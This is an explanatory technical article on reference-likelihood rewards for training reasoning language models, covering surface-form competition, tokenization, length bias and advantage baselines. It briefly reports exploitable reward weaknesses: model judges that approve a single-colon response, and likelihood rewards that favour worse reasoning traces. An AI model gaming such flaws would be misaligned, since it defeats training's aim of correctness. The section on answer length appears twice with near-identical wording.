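# Surface-Form and Length Bias in Reference-Likelihood Rewards, and How They Are Corrected

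## What is a reference-likelihood reward, and what does it measure?

A reference-likelihood reward is used in reinforcement learning to train language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The training data include a correct answer to each question, called the reference answer. After the model writes its reasoning, the reward depends on how likely the model is to write the reference answer next, so nobody has to judge the model's own answer. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a reward, and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely.

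The *policy* is the model being trained. It writes a *reasoning trace* before its answer, and one sampled trace together with its answer is a *rollout*. The *reference answer* is the exact string given as the answer in the training data. An answer's *surface form* is its exact wording. "8 minutes", "8 min" and "eight minutes" are three surface forms of the same answer, and a dataset usually contains only one of them.

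### Why anyone would do without a checker

The more common approach is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program extracts the policy's final answer, compares it with the reference, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This works well for mathematics and code, but much less well elsewhere. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong mathematical answer but recognise only 86 to 93% of right ones on average. On general-science questions, they recognise only 35 to 58%. In one audit the survey cites, 38.5% of the 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected were correct, and the checker had usually rejected these because of their language, formatting or notation.

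A second language model can judge answers instead, but it tends to accept wrong ones. One judge in the same survey had a false-positive rate of 33.6% on a standard set of mathematics problems, and some judges approve a response consisting of a single colon. A judge also takes up memory throughout training. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) consider it impossible to write rules by hand for free-form answers in law or medicine, because natural language varies too much.

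The reference-likelihood reward needs neither rules nor a judge, only the policy and the stored answer.

### Scoring an answer the policy did not write

A language model handles text in *tokens*, chunks that are often a word or part of a word. At each point, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. These probabilities are conditional, so "minutes" may be very likely after "The kettle takes 8" and very unlikely after "The kettle is made of".

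*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called VeriFree, in which the policy writes eight responses to a question. The software splits each response into trace and answer, then replaces the answer with the reference. The policy processes the patched text in one forward pass, a single run of the network over existing text. This gives the next-token probabilities at every position, and the software reads off those for the reference's tokens. Scoring adds little time because it takes only one pass, while generating text takes one step per token. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the policy doesn't need to write its own answer.

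The policy scores each reference token given the reference tokens before it, and this has large consequences. After "8", for example, "minutes" may look likely even if the trace was leading to a different number.

In an invented example, the policy must work out how long a tank takes to fill. The reference is "8 minutes", which the policy's tokenizer splits into two tokens. Trace A sets up the problem correctly, trace B is muddled, and trace C supports a different number. The two tokens have probabilities (0.6, 0.95) after A, (0.1, 0.9) after B and (0.05, 0.85) after C. With no reasoning they have probabilities (0.2, 0.9), so B and C both make the reference less likely than it would be without any reasoning.

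### Four ways to turn token probabilities into a reward

Write p₁, p₂, …, pₙ for the probabilities of the reference's n tokens. Four formulas cover most of the literature:

- **Sequence probability:** p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. VeriFree uses this, on references of fewer than seven tokens.
- **Log-probability reward:** log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ, the logarithm of the sequence probability.
- **Average log-probability:** the log-probability divided by n.
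- **Mean token probability:** (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n, the choice in RLPR.

With natural logarithms, the three traces score as follows.

| Score of "8 minutes" | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.570 | 0.090 | 0.0425 |
| Log-probability | −0.562 | −2.408 | −3.158 |
| Average log-probability | −0.281 | −1.204 | −1.579 |
| Mean token probability | 0.775 | 0.500 | 0.450 |

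All four rank A first and C last, but they space the traces very differently. B and C have similar sequence probabilities, both near zero. Their log-probabilities are further apart because C's probability is about half of B's, and halving a probability lowers its logarithm by 0.69 whether it starts at 0.8 or 0.0008.

The mean token probability varies less between traces than the product does. Yu and colleagues chose the mean for this reason, since a single unlikely token, perhaps only a synonym, can make the product very small. They compare token probabilities of (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) with (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). The product rises fivefold, while the mean rises only from 0.537 to 0.550. The drawback is that easy tokens can hide a low probability on the token that matters. In the table, trace B scores 0.5 although the policy gives the number 8 a probability of just 0.1, because the easy word "minutes"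 makes up half of the average. The mean can also reverse a ranking, since token probabilities of (0.1, 0.95) have a higher mean than (0.5, 0.5) but a much lower product.

### The exact-match identity

Of the four, only the sequence probability is the chance of a definite event. Fix a question x and a trace z, and let the policy sample an answer y. Suppose a strict checker pays 1 if y is the reference string y\* and 0 otherwise. The expected payment is a sum over every answer the policy might write, and all terms but one are zero:

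E[1{y = y\*}] = Σ π(y | x, z) · 1{y = y\*} = π(y\* | x, z)

Here π(y | x, z) is the probability the policy gives to answer y, and the sum runs over all y. What survives is the sequence probability of the reference. So VeriFree has the same expected reward as training against an exact-match checker. (Strictly, the string must include whatever marks the end of the answer, or "8 minutes and 20 seconds" would count as a match. The invented example leaves the end marker out.)

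Computing this expectation avoids the noise that comes from sampling answers. After trace C, the policy would write "8 minutes" about once in 24 attempts, so eight attempts would all earn zero about 70% of the time. A trainer who saw only zeros could not tell C from a trace with no chance of leading to that answer. The likelihood reward for C is 0.0425 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that their gradient estimate (the estimated direction in which to adjust the policy) never has a higher variance than the estimate from sampled answers and a checker.

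But the proof relies on the strong assumption that exactly one string is correct. Zhou and colleagues give the counterexample of "8/5" and "1.6", which any sensible grader would treat as equal. In the tank example, suppose that after trace A the policy writes "8 minutes" 57% of the time and "eight minutes" another 38%. It is then right 95% of the time, but its reward is 0.57. Gupta and Joshi interpret VeriFree as trading the false positives of a model judge for the false negatives of exact match, which seems right. Even this version, which has the cleanest theory, rewards a specific string, so the reward reflects whether the meaning is correct only to the extent that the policy words its correct answers as the dataset does.

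When Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the average probability of the reference had a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. This is encouraging evidence that the reward is a good stand-in for correctness, but it is weaker than it looks, because both quantities tend to rise during training and could correlate for that reason alone. It also doesn't show whether the reward scores the better of two traces for the same question higher, which is what training relies on.

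### Comparing rollouts of the same question

A reward of 0.57 might be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one, so trainers usually compare rollouts for the same question. They use the *group-relative advantage*, which is a rollout's reward minus the average reward for that question. Training makes the tokens of a trace more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

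Two versions matter here. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also divides by the standard deviation. For G rollouts with rewards R₁ to R_G,

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε)

where ε is a small constant that guards against division by zero. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does not divide. It subtracts the average reward of the *other* rollouts, so that no rollout's reward enters its own baseline, a choice that keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Kool and colleagues proposed RLOO in 2019, and *Back to Basics* (2024) made the case for it in language models. The two baselines differ less than they seem to. Since the other rewards sum to G · mean(R) − Rᵢ, a line of algebra gives

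Rᵢ − (average of the others) = G/(G−1) · (Rᵢ − mean(R))

so RLOO is plain mean-subtraction times a constant, 1.5 for three rollouts and about 1.14 for eight.

Now suppose a reward mixes something useful with something unwanted. Write it as Rᵢ = a·uᵢ + b + cᵢ, where uᵢ is the quality of trace i, a (positive) and b are the same for every rollout of the question, and cᵢ is a distortion that changes with the trace. Subtracting the mean leaves

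Rᵢ − mean(R) = a·(uᵢ − mean(u)) + (cᵢ − mean(c))

The constant b has gone, under GRPO and RLOO alike. The factor a is still there. If there is no cᵢ, the standard deviation of the rewards is a times the standard deviation of u, so GRPO's division removes a while RLOO keeps it. And neither method removes cᵢ. In words: **a term that is the same for all rollouts of a question cancels; a common scale factor cancels only under division by the standard deviation; a term that varies with the reasoning trace survives.**

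*MO-GRPO* (2025) gives a short proof of the GRPO half of this rule. *ViRA* (2026) also covers leave-one-out, and adds that dividing all advantages in a batch by one shared number does not help, because the scale differs from question to question. Gupta and Joshi's survey applies the rule to ordinary checkers. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, at random, wrong answers earn 0.1 on average and right ones earn 0.7. The 0.1 is a constant and drops out, and the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, which is a scale factor. Only errors that depend on what the policy wrote can train it toward the wrong behavior.

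The tank example shows the rule at work (with ε ignored):

| Advantage | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, RLOO | 0.50 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| Sequence probability, GRPO | 1.41 | −0.61 | −0.80 |
| Log-probability, RLOO | 2.22 | −0.55 | −1.67 |
| Log-probability, GRPO | 1.36 | −0.33 | −1.02 |
| Average log-probability, RLOO | 1.11 | −0.27 | −0.84 |
| Average log-probability, GRPO | 1.36 | −0.33 | −1.02 |
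| Mean token probability, RLOO | 0.30 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Mean token probability, GRPO | 1.40 | −0.52 | −0.87 |

Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens halves every RLOO advantage and changes nothing under GRPO, because all rollouts share the same two-token reference. Yu and colleagues also say that length normalization is redundant under GRPO for their own formula.

### Where the rule stops

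The scale of the rewards does not always cancel. GRPO's ε prevents cancellation when the rewards differ by amounts as small as ε, which can happen with the sequence probabilities of long references. Scale can also matter through data selection. Yu and colleagues drop questions whose rewards have a low standard deviation, so a factor that shrinks all the rewards for a question makes that question more likely to be dropped.

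In several methods, the advantage weights only part of the update. VeriFree makes good traces more probable, weighted by the RLOO advantage, and also makes the reference answer more probable after each trace, weighted by the raw reward Rᵢ. The second weight has no baseline, so a constant in the reward does not cancel. For the log-probability reward, Kwiatkowski and colleagues derive a weight of 1 for every trace. Zhou and colleagues object to a fixed weight because, if a trace concludes that there are 7 apples and the reference is 6, the update still trains the policy to write "6" after an argument for 7. In the tank example, VeriFree would train the policy to write "8 minutes" with a weight of 0.57 after trace A and 0.0425 after trace C. RLPR avoids this problem by updating on the response the policy wrote, including its own answer.

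By this rule, some effects of the reference's wording cancel, because every rollout of a question is scored against the same string. Suppose "minutes" had probability 0.9 after all three traces. It would add log 0.9 to each log-probability score and 0.45 to each mean token probability, and both constants would cancel. It would multiply each sequence probability by 0.9, a factor that GRPO removes but RLOO does not.

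But "minutes" has probability 0.95 after A and 0.85 after C, so part of its effect remains in every formula. The unit word accounts for about 4% of the gap between A and C in log-probability and about 15% of the gap in mean token probability, even though the traces differ mainly in the number and hardly at all in the unit.

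## How do phrasing, formatting and tokenization change the probability of a correct answer?

The probabilities of all the strings a policy could write after a trace add up to 1, so the more likely it is to write "eight minutes", the less probability remains for "8 minutes". *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this effect its name. Because the different wordings of a correct answer split its probability, each can score low even if the policy is almost certain to answer correctly.

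### How a correct answer gets a low score

Holtzman and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions without listing the options in the prompt. They computed the probability of each option as a continuation of the question and took the most probable one as the model's answer. One question asks what a man should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model may well assign more probability to "bathtub", which is just as good an answer but isn't an option, and this leaves less probability for "whirlpool bath".

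In another example, GPT-3 correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America. If the option reads "U.S. of A." instead, GPT-3 gives "Canada" the higher probability, although only the wording of the correct answer has changed. Even small changes can greatly lower the probability. As a reason for a bar closing, "it was 3 AM" has a log-probability of about −16 under GPT-3, and "it was 3:30AM" has about −20. Assuming natural logarithms, the first answer is about 55 times as probable as the second, though both are equally sensible.

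Reference answers have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues include a training question about the type of object whose distance astronomers measure with the period-luminosity relation. Their policy answers "Cepheid variables", and the reference is "cepheid variable stars". Any human grader would accept the policy's answer, but the reference has a lowercase first letter, a singular "variable" and an extra noun, none of which can be predicted from the question. The policy capitalizes "Cepheid" throughout its trace, so the lowercase "c" was probably an unlikely way to start the answer.

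It isn't always clear which strings count as the same answer, either. Another of their questions asks which class covers a black-and-white placard with a skull and crossbones, and the reference is "Class 6". In its trace, the policy narrows this down to Division 6.1, a part of Class 6, before answering "Class 6". Many graders would also have accepted "Class 6, Division 6.1", which isn't a synonym of the reference because it is more specific.

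### How much competition is there?

Holtzman and colleagues found that scoring options by pointwise mutual information, which compares an option's probability with and without the question, gave higher accuracy on most datasets. They credited the gain to reduced competition but did not measure competition directly. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, objected that accuracy can rise for other reasons and proposed a formal measure of competition.

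Let ℓ be one of the listed options for a question x, and let G(ℓ) be the set of all strings that mean the same as ℓ, including ℓ itself. The amount of competition is

SFC(x) = Σ [P(G(ℓ) | x) − P(ℓ | x)]

where the sum runs over the options. Nobody can list every string in G(ℓ), so it is rarely possible to compute this exactly, but it has an upper limit. If the listed options have a total probability of M, their synonyms can have at most the rest, so SFC(x) ≤ 1 − M.

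The limit also implies that competition can't have changed the model's choice if 1 − M is smaller than the gap between the two most probable options. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, then 1 − M = 0.1 is left for all other strings. Even if every one of those strings were a synonym of "puddle", their combined probability with "puddle" would be only 0.45, and "puddle" would still lose.

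Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three multiple-choice datasets. Few choices were safe in this sense when the prompt contained the question without the options. On MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, 2.2% were safe with the open model OPT 30B and 4.6% with GPT-3 davinci, even though the prompt included eight example questions with their answers. When the prompt listed the options by letter and the model had to give only a letter, these figures rose to 88.6% and 98.4%.

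A reference-likelihood reward is more like the prompt without options, since the prompt doesn't show how the dataset words its answers. A trace that states the answer first can narrow down the wording, though. The low percentages show only that competition could have affected most choices, and a choice that isn't safe can still be correct.

Their more surprising finding is that listing the options moved probability onto them for all six models but often didn't improve accuracy. Across prompts on MMLU, the rank correlation between the probability on the options and accuracy was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003, two models with extra training after next-token prediction. For OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, which had no such training, it was −0.84.

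Part of the explanation seems to be that a model learns the acceptable wordings and the right answer from different parts of the prompt. On MMLU, showing the options without the question raised their total probability from 0 to 67% on average. Adding the question raised it by only about 3 points but raised accuracy by about 12 points. So the probability of the listed options can rise a lot without the model getting much better at choosing between them. This is another reason to be cautious about the 0.82 correlation between the reference answer's probability and accuracy in VeriFree's training, since some of the rise in probability may come from the policy learning how the dataset words its answers.

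### Does competition matter if the string stays the same?

Multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities of different strings after the same text, whereas reference-likelihood rewards in training compare the probability of the same string after different traces. Holtzman and colleagues argue that competition between surface forms disappears in the second case, which would mean that these rewards mostly avoid it.

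They tested the argument on COPA, a dataset of causes and effects. Normally, the model scores "it was 3 AM" and "it was crowded" as continuations of "the bar closed because". The researchers instead scored "the bar closed" as a continuation of "it was 3 AM so" and "it was crowded so". This removed the penalty for an unusual time of night. "The bar closed" had a log-probability of about −12 after both "3 AM" and "3:30AM".

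The overall results are weaker than this example. Reversing the questions raised the accuracy of plain probability scoring for four of the eight models, lowered it for three and left one unchanged, with an average gain of 0.7 points. Less natural phrasing in the reversed questions may hide part of the benefit, but these results aren't strong evidence that competition had greatly reduced accuracy.

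More importantly, the argument depends on an assumption that often fails for reasoning traces. Write q for the probability that the policy gives a right answer in any wording, and s for the share of those right answers that use the reference's wording. The sequence probability of the reference is then

r = q × s

If s is the same after every trace, Holtzman and colleagues are right, because a common scale factor can't change the ranking.

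But s usually depends on the trace. "It was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" are nearly the same context, so it isn't surprising that the same continuation is equally likely after both. Reasoning traces can differ much more. A trace that calculates in seconds and ends with 480 makes "8 minutes" less likely than a trace that calculates in minutes, though both are correct.

### How the reward can prefer the worse trace

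In an invented example, trace D leads to a right answer 80% of the time. The policy is equally likely to write that answer as "8 minutes", "8 min", "eight minutes" or "480 seconds", so each has a probability of 0.2. Trace E leads to a right answer only 50% of the time. After it, the policy writes "8 minutes", the reference's wording, with probability 0.45 and "8 min" with probability 0.05. No wrong answer begins with "8".

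| | Trace D | Trace E |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a right answer (q) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Share in the reference's wording (s) | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Sequence probability (q × s) | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Mean token probability | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| RLOO advantage with a perfect grader | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| RLOO advantage with the sequence probability | −0.25 | 0.25 |

A perfect grader would prefer D, but E gets the higher reward, so training would make the worse reasoning more common. The token "8" has a probability of 0.4 after D and 0.5 after E, and "minutes" then has a probability of 0.5 after D and 0.9 after E, so the other formulas also give E the higher reward.

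Comparing rollouts of the same question doesn't help either. Since log r = log q + log s, subtracting the two traces' average from each term leaves D with +0.235 for correctness and −0.640 for wording, a total of −0.405. Here log s is the distortion c in the cancellation rule, and because it differs between traces, only its average cancels. GRPO therefore gives D an advantage of −1 and E an advantage of +1, the reverse of what it would give with a perfect grader.

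The ranking is wrong whenever the ratio of the wording shares, s(E)/s(D), is larger than the ratio of the chances of being right, q(D)/q(E). In this example the ratios are 3.6 and 1.6. If the traces were closer in quality, with q at 0.95 and 0.90, a 6% difference in s would reverse the ranking.

This suggests that wording matters most for questions the policy already answers well. A perfect grader would give nearly the same reward to every rollout of such a question, but the likelihood reward would still vary with the wording. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even small variations would become advantages of normal size. Yu and colleagues drop questions whose rewards have a low standard deviation, which should remove some of these questions but won't remove those where wording alone makes the rewards vary a lot.

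But if a policy learns to word its answers as the dataset does, s will be near 1 after most traces, and competition will matter less. How close s gets to 1 depends on how consistent the dataset's wording is. If one reference reads "8 minutes" and the next reads "480 s", the policy can't learn which form to predict.

Wiegreffe and colleagues show when a ranking is safe for multiple choice, but the reference's likelihoods after two traces can't prove by themselves that the traces are ranked correctly. Suppose the reference has probability r₁ after one trace and a lower probability r₂ after another. The first trace is certainly better if r₁ is larger than r₂ plus all the probability that other correct wordings might have after the second trace. A trainer who knows only r₁ and r₂ has to assume that this extra probability could be as high as 1 − r₂, so the condition becomes r₁ > 1, which is impossible.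 The trainer also needs some information about the other answers the policy would write, for example from sampling some of them.

### One string has many token sequences

Even if everyone agreed on the wording, there would be a smaller problem of the same type one level down. A tokenizer converts a string into one standard sequence of tokens, but the policy can often write the same string in other ways. It might write "minutes" as a single token, or as "min" followed by "utes", or letter by letter. All of these look the same to a reader. The full probability of a string is a sum over every token sequence that spells it:

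P(string) = Σ P(token sequence)

The reward uses only one term of this sum, so it can underestimate the probability of the string but never overestimate it. Computing the whole sum directly is impractical for all but short strings, because a string of m characters can be divided into tokens in up to 2^(m−1) ways. For the nine characters of "8 minutes", that is up to 256 ways.

The missing terms are probably small in the middle of an answer, because language models are normally trained on standard tokenizations and seldom produce others. If the loss is about the same after every trace, most of it cancels. The boundary between the trace and the reference is more troublesome, because the software joins two pieces of text that the policy didn't write together.

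Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so that " blue", including the space, is one token. If a trace ends with a space and the software then adds the token for "blue", the result is a lone space followed by "blue". The policy would rarely write this sequence, so the reference gets a low probability however good the reasoning is. If every trace ends the same way, the penalty is roughly constant and does little harm. But if some traces end with a space and others with a line break, the penalty varies with the trace and doesn't cancel out of the advantage.

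Zhou and colleagues faced a similar problem in VeriFree. Their prompt tells the policy to put its answer after an `<answer>` tag. Ending the trace after the tag's closing bracket is unreliable because a tokenizer can merge the bracket with the characters that follow it. The bracket may then end up in one token before the policy's own answer and in a different token before the reference. They considered marking the boundary with a new special token, but such a token would be absent from a base model's earlier training, and adding it could harm performance.

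They solve this by ending the trace just before the closing bracket, so the bracket belongs to the answer. Standard tokenizers have no token containing "r>", so the cut always falls between two tokens. The software can stop generating the trace when it reaches this point.

To test this choice, Zhou and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model using the more obvious cut. Training became unstable, and the model did worse on MMLU-Pro. They blame *off-policy* data, meaning the update used token sequences the policy hadn't produced. So the position of a single character can matter a good deal, at least for a small model. The experiment doesn't show whether the harm came from a distorted reward, a distorted update, or both.

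### Does the prompt template matter?

The prompt template also affects the probability of the reference, because it tells the policy how to format its answer. Yu and colleagues compared three templates by training Qwen2.5-3B on VeriFree's dataset with both RLPR and VeriFree. They took one template from VeriFree and another from DeepSeek-R1, and made the third by moving the format instructions into the user's message.

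RLPR's average score on seven benchmarks was about the same with every template. VeriFree was much more sensitive, and its score dropped by 8.0 points at training step 400 with its own template. This is odd because VeriFree's template worked better than the researchers' own when they ran VeriFree on a 7-billion-parameter model for their main comparison. The best template may depend on the model, or the results may vary between runs.

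The formulas may well explain part of the difference, since one unlikely formatting token lowers a product much more than a mean. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two methods differ in several other ways. RLPR subtracts a no-reasoning baseline and drops some questions, while VeriFree also trains the policy directly on the reference answer. Yu and colleagues also designed one of the two methods they compared, and they used a smaller batch than in their main experiments (128 instead of 768), so an independent test with several runs per template would be valuable.

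### How well does the reward agree with human graders?

Yu and colleagues provide some direct evidence of how often wording distorts the reward, which the examples above don't show. They took questions from a general dataset and a mathematical one, and sampled eight responses to each from a reasoning model released by other researchers. Human annotators marked every response right or wrong. The final test used 50 questions from each dataset, chosen at random from those with both right and wrong responses.

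For each question, they ranked the responses by reward and computed the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. The AUC compares responses to the same question, unlike the correlation of 0.82 from VeriFree's training.

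On the general questions, a rule-based checker had an AUC of 0.61 and a model trained as a verifier had 0.69. Yu and colleagues report that the mean token probability did at least 20% better than the verifier, which is an AUC of at least about 0.83 if the improvement is relative, or 0.89 if it is in percentage points. On mathematics, the rule-based checker had 0.95 and the verifier 0.92, and the mean token probability did at least 2% better than the verifier. It also beat the sequence likelihood on both datasets. Even the probabilities from a model with half a billion parameters ranked responses better than the verifier did.

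The low scores for the rules and the verifier partly reflect how AUC treats yes-or-no judgments. If a checker accepts a fraction t of right responses and a fraction f of wrong ones, its AUC is

AUC = 1/2 + (t − f)/2

An AUC of 0.61 therefore means that the rules accepted right responses only 22 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The difference was 38 points for the verifier. Many pairs of responses must have been ties, and a graded reward can get a higher AUC by ordering these pairs even slightly better than chance. This also helps in training, because the policy learns nothing from a tie.

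Each dataset has only 50 questions, so an average AUC of 0.83 has a 95% margin of error of up to about 0.10, depending on how much AUC varies between questions. This is precise enough to conclude that the reward ranks responses far better than guessing. On general questions, it very likely also ranks them better than the rules do, and probably better than the verifier does. On mathematics, a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance.

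A sample this small can also miss rare problems. If wording reversed the ranking for one question in 50, a random sample of 50 questions would contain no such case 36% of the time. The causes of the mistakes that did occur also can't be determined from the human labels. When a right response scored below a wrong one, either competition between wordings or the scoring model's failure to follow the reasoning could have been the cause.

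The model that wrote these responses also had not been trained on this reward. During training, the policy scores its own traces and learns to produce whatever scores well. If traces that lead to the dataset's wording score higher than equally good traces that don't, they will become more common, and the ranking may become less accurate after a few hundred steps. Repeating the test on responses from later in training would show whether this happens.

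## How does the length of the reference answer distort the reward, and does averaging per token fix it?

Each extra token in a reference answer multiplies the sequence probability by another number below 1, so the probability falls roughly exponentially with length. This happens even if the policy always answers correctly, because a longer text involves more choices of wording.

After Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical proofs, the reference proofs still had an average log-probability of −1.11 nats (natural-log units) per token. This corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.33, which is respectable for free text. But a 200-token proof with this average has a total log-probability of −222 nats, and therefore a sequence probability of e⁻²²², or about 10⁻⁹⁶.

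The policy can't learn from a reward this small. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, and the proof's likelihood reaches that limit after about 93 tokens. Every rollout would get a reward of exactly zero, so every advantage would be zero too.

Even with perfect precision and no ε, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would help only a little. If one trace makes each of the 200 tokens in the reference answer 5% more likely than another trace does, it makes the whole answer about 17,000 times as likely. One rollout in a group of eight would usually get nearly all of the reward, and GRPO would give it an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. Training would reinforce one trace per question, often because it was slightly better per token, and would penalize the second-best trace about as much as the worst.

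For VeriFree, Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose reference answer has fewer than seven tokens, then used a larger model to remove low-quality questions, which left about 61,000. They say they did this to improve the data and make the dataset smaller. Yu and colleagues see the token limit as a way to avoid unstable rewards, and object that it makes the data much less varied. The limit excludes almost any answer that needs a full sentence.

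Zhou and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a dataset that includes longer references. It scored slightly lower than with the short references on MMLU-Pro (63.2% against 63.5%) and on SuperGPQA, a large graduate-level test (34.5% against 35.1%). It scored higher on GPQA-Diamond, a small set of difficult science questions (45.5% against 42.4%, a difference of about six questions).

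These results might seem to show that VeriFree can learn from long references, but I doubt that they do.

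## How does the length of the reference answer distort the reward, and does averaging per token fix it?

Each extra token in a reference answer multiplies the sequence probability by another number below 1, so the probability falls roughly exponentially with length. This happens even if the policy reliably answers correctly, because a long text involves many small choices of wording.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical proofs. After training, the reference proofs still had an average log-probability of about −1.11 nats (natural-log units) per token. This corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.33, which is respectable for free text. At that average, a 200-token proof has a total log-probability of −222 and a sequence probability of e⁻²²², or about 10⁻⁹⁶.

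The policy can't learn from a reward this small. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, and the proof's likelihood reaches that limit after about 93 tokens. Every rollout would get a reward of exactly zero, so every advantage would be zero too.

Even with perfect precision and no ε, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would help only a little. If one trace makes each of the reference answer's 200 tokens 5% more likely than another trace does, it makes the whole answer about 17,000 times as likely. In a group of eight rollouts, one would often have nearly all of the reward. GRPO would give that rollout an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. Training would then reinforce one trace per question, even though it might be only slightly better than the others, and would penalize the second-best trace about as much as the worst.

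VeriFree mostly avoids the problem by leaving out long references. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose reference has fewer than seven tokens, which excludes almost any answer that needs a full sentence. They then used a larger model to remove low-quality questions, which left about 61,000. They say they did this to improve the data and make the dataset smaller. Yu and colleagues see the length limit as a way to avoid unstable rewards, and object that it makes the data much less varied.

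Zhou and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a dataset that includes longer references. It scored slightly lower than the model trained only on short references on MMLU-Pro (63.2% against 63.5%) and on SuperGPQA, a large graduate-level test (34.5% against 35.1%). It scored higher on GPQA-Diamond, a small set of difficult science questions (45.5% against 42.4%), but the difference is only about six questions.

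VeriFree may have reached these scores by learning only from the short references. Both parts of its update shrink with the sequence probability, so a question with a long reference has almost no influence on training. Zhou and colleagues don't report how long the references were, so we can't tell whether VeriFree also learned from long ones.

### Adding logarithms instead

The log-probability reward doesn't vanish, because it is a sum. The 200-token proof scores −222, and a slightly better trace might raise this to −212. But long references now have too much influence, at least under RLOO.

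Suppose better reasoning raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05. The reward rises by 0.1 for a two-token reference and by 10 for a 200-token one, so the question with the longer reference has 100 times the influence on training. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes this difference, and so does GRPO.

Averaging per token changes how much each question counts, but not which trace scores higher on a given question. Summing gives every token the same weight, as ordinary next-token training does, while averaging gives questions more equal weight. A long proof may deserve more weight than a one-word answer, but probably not 100 times more, because many of its tokens have little to do with the reasoning.

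Averaging per token made little difference for Kwiatkowski and colleagues, who used RLOO. On short answers, with 32 rollouts per question, the plain and averaged log-probability rewards led to accuracies within 0.8 points of each other. On long answers, the plain reward did better in all four experiments, but only by 0.003 to 0.006 nats. This is a little surprising, since they measured the average log-probability per answer, which the averaged reward directly optimizes. But they trained on each dataset separately, and the weighting would matter most in a dataset that mixed one-number answers with whole proofs.

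### Averages, roots and ranks

Taking the n-th root of the sequence probability also removes the exponential shrinkage, and gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.33, both the geometric mean and the arithmetic mean (the mean token probability) are 0.33 at any length.

The two means respond very differently to an unlikely token, as the example from Yu and colleagues shows:

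| Score | Tokens (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) | Tokens (0.05, 0.7, 0.9) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.0063 | 0.0315 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean | 0.18 | 0.32 | 1.7 |
| Mean token probability | 0.54 | 0.55 | 1.02 |

How much the difference between 0.01 and 0.05 should affect the reward depends on what the first token is, but none of the formulas takes that into account. If the token is a synonym that the policy wouldn't have chosen, the difference is mostly noise and should have almost no effect. If it is the number that the question asks for, the difference is evidence that the second trace is better.

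Yu and colleagues argue that noise from unlikely tokens gets worse with length, because a longer reference is more likely to contain at least one. If each token has a 2% chance of being a very unlikely choice, a five-token reference has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a 100-token reference has about an 87% chance.

NOVER, a method that Liu, Qi and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead rewards a rollout according to where its perplexity ranks among the rollouts for the same question. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean. Length then has no effect on the size of the reward. Ranking by the sequence probability, its logarithm or its n-th root would give the same order, and so the same rewards.

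However, ranks discard the size of the differences between traces. In the tank example from the first section, "8 minutes" has a perplexity of 1.3 after trace A, 3.3 after trace B and 4.8 after trace C. If the traces get 2, 1 and 0 points by rank, the muddled trace B gets the average reward and so an advantage of zero, although its perplexity is closer to C's than to A's. Ranks can also turn a trivial difference in wording into a full step in reward.

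### The largest reported gain from averaging

Yu and colleagues report a large benefit from the mean token probability. With RLPR, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.4% on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems, and 56.5% on Minerva, a set of mathematical and scientific problems. When they replaced the mean with what they call the sequence likelihood, the scores fell by 21.9 and 22.3 points. Removing either of two other parts of the method lowered the scores by less than 3 points.

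It isn't clear which formula they tested. When they introduce the reward, they define sequence likelihood as the n-th root of the product of the token probabilities. But when they describe the experiment, they say that changing one token's probability from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ can change the reward tenfold. This is true of the plain product, but with the n-th root, the reward would change by a factor of only 2.2 for a three-token reference and 1.3 for a ten-token one. They also compare their approach with VeriFree, which uses the plain product.

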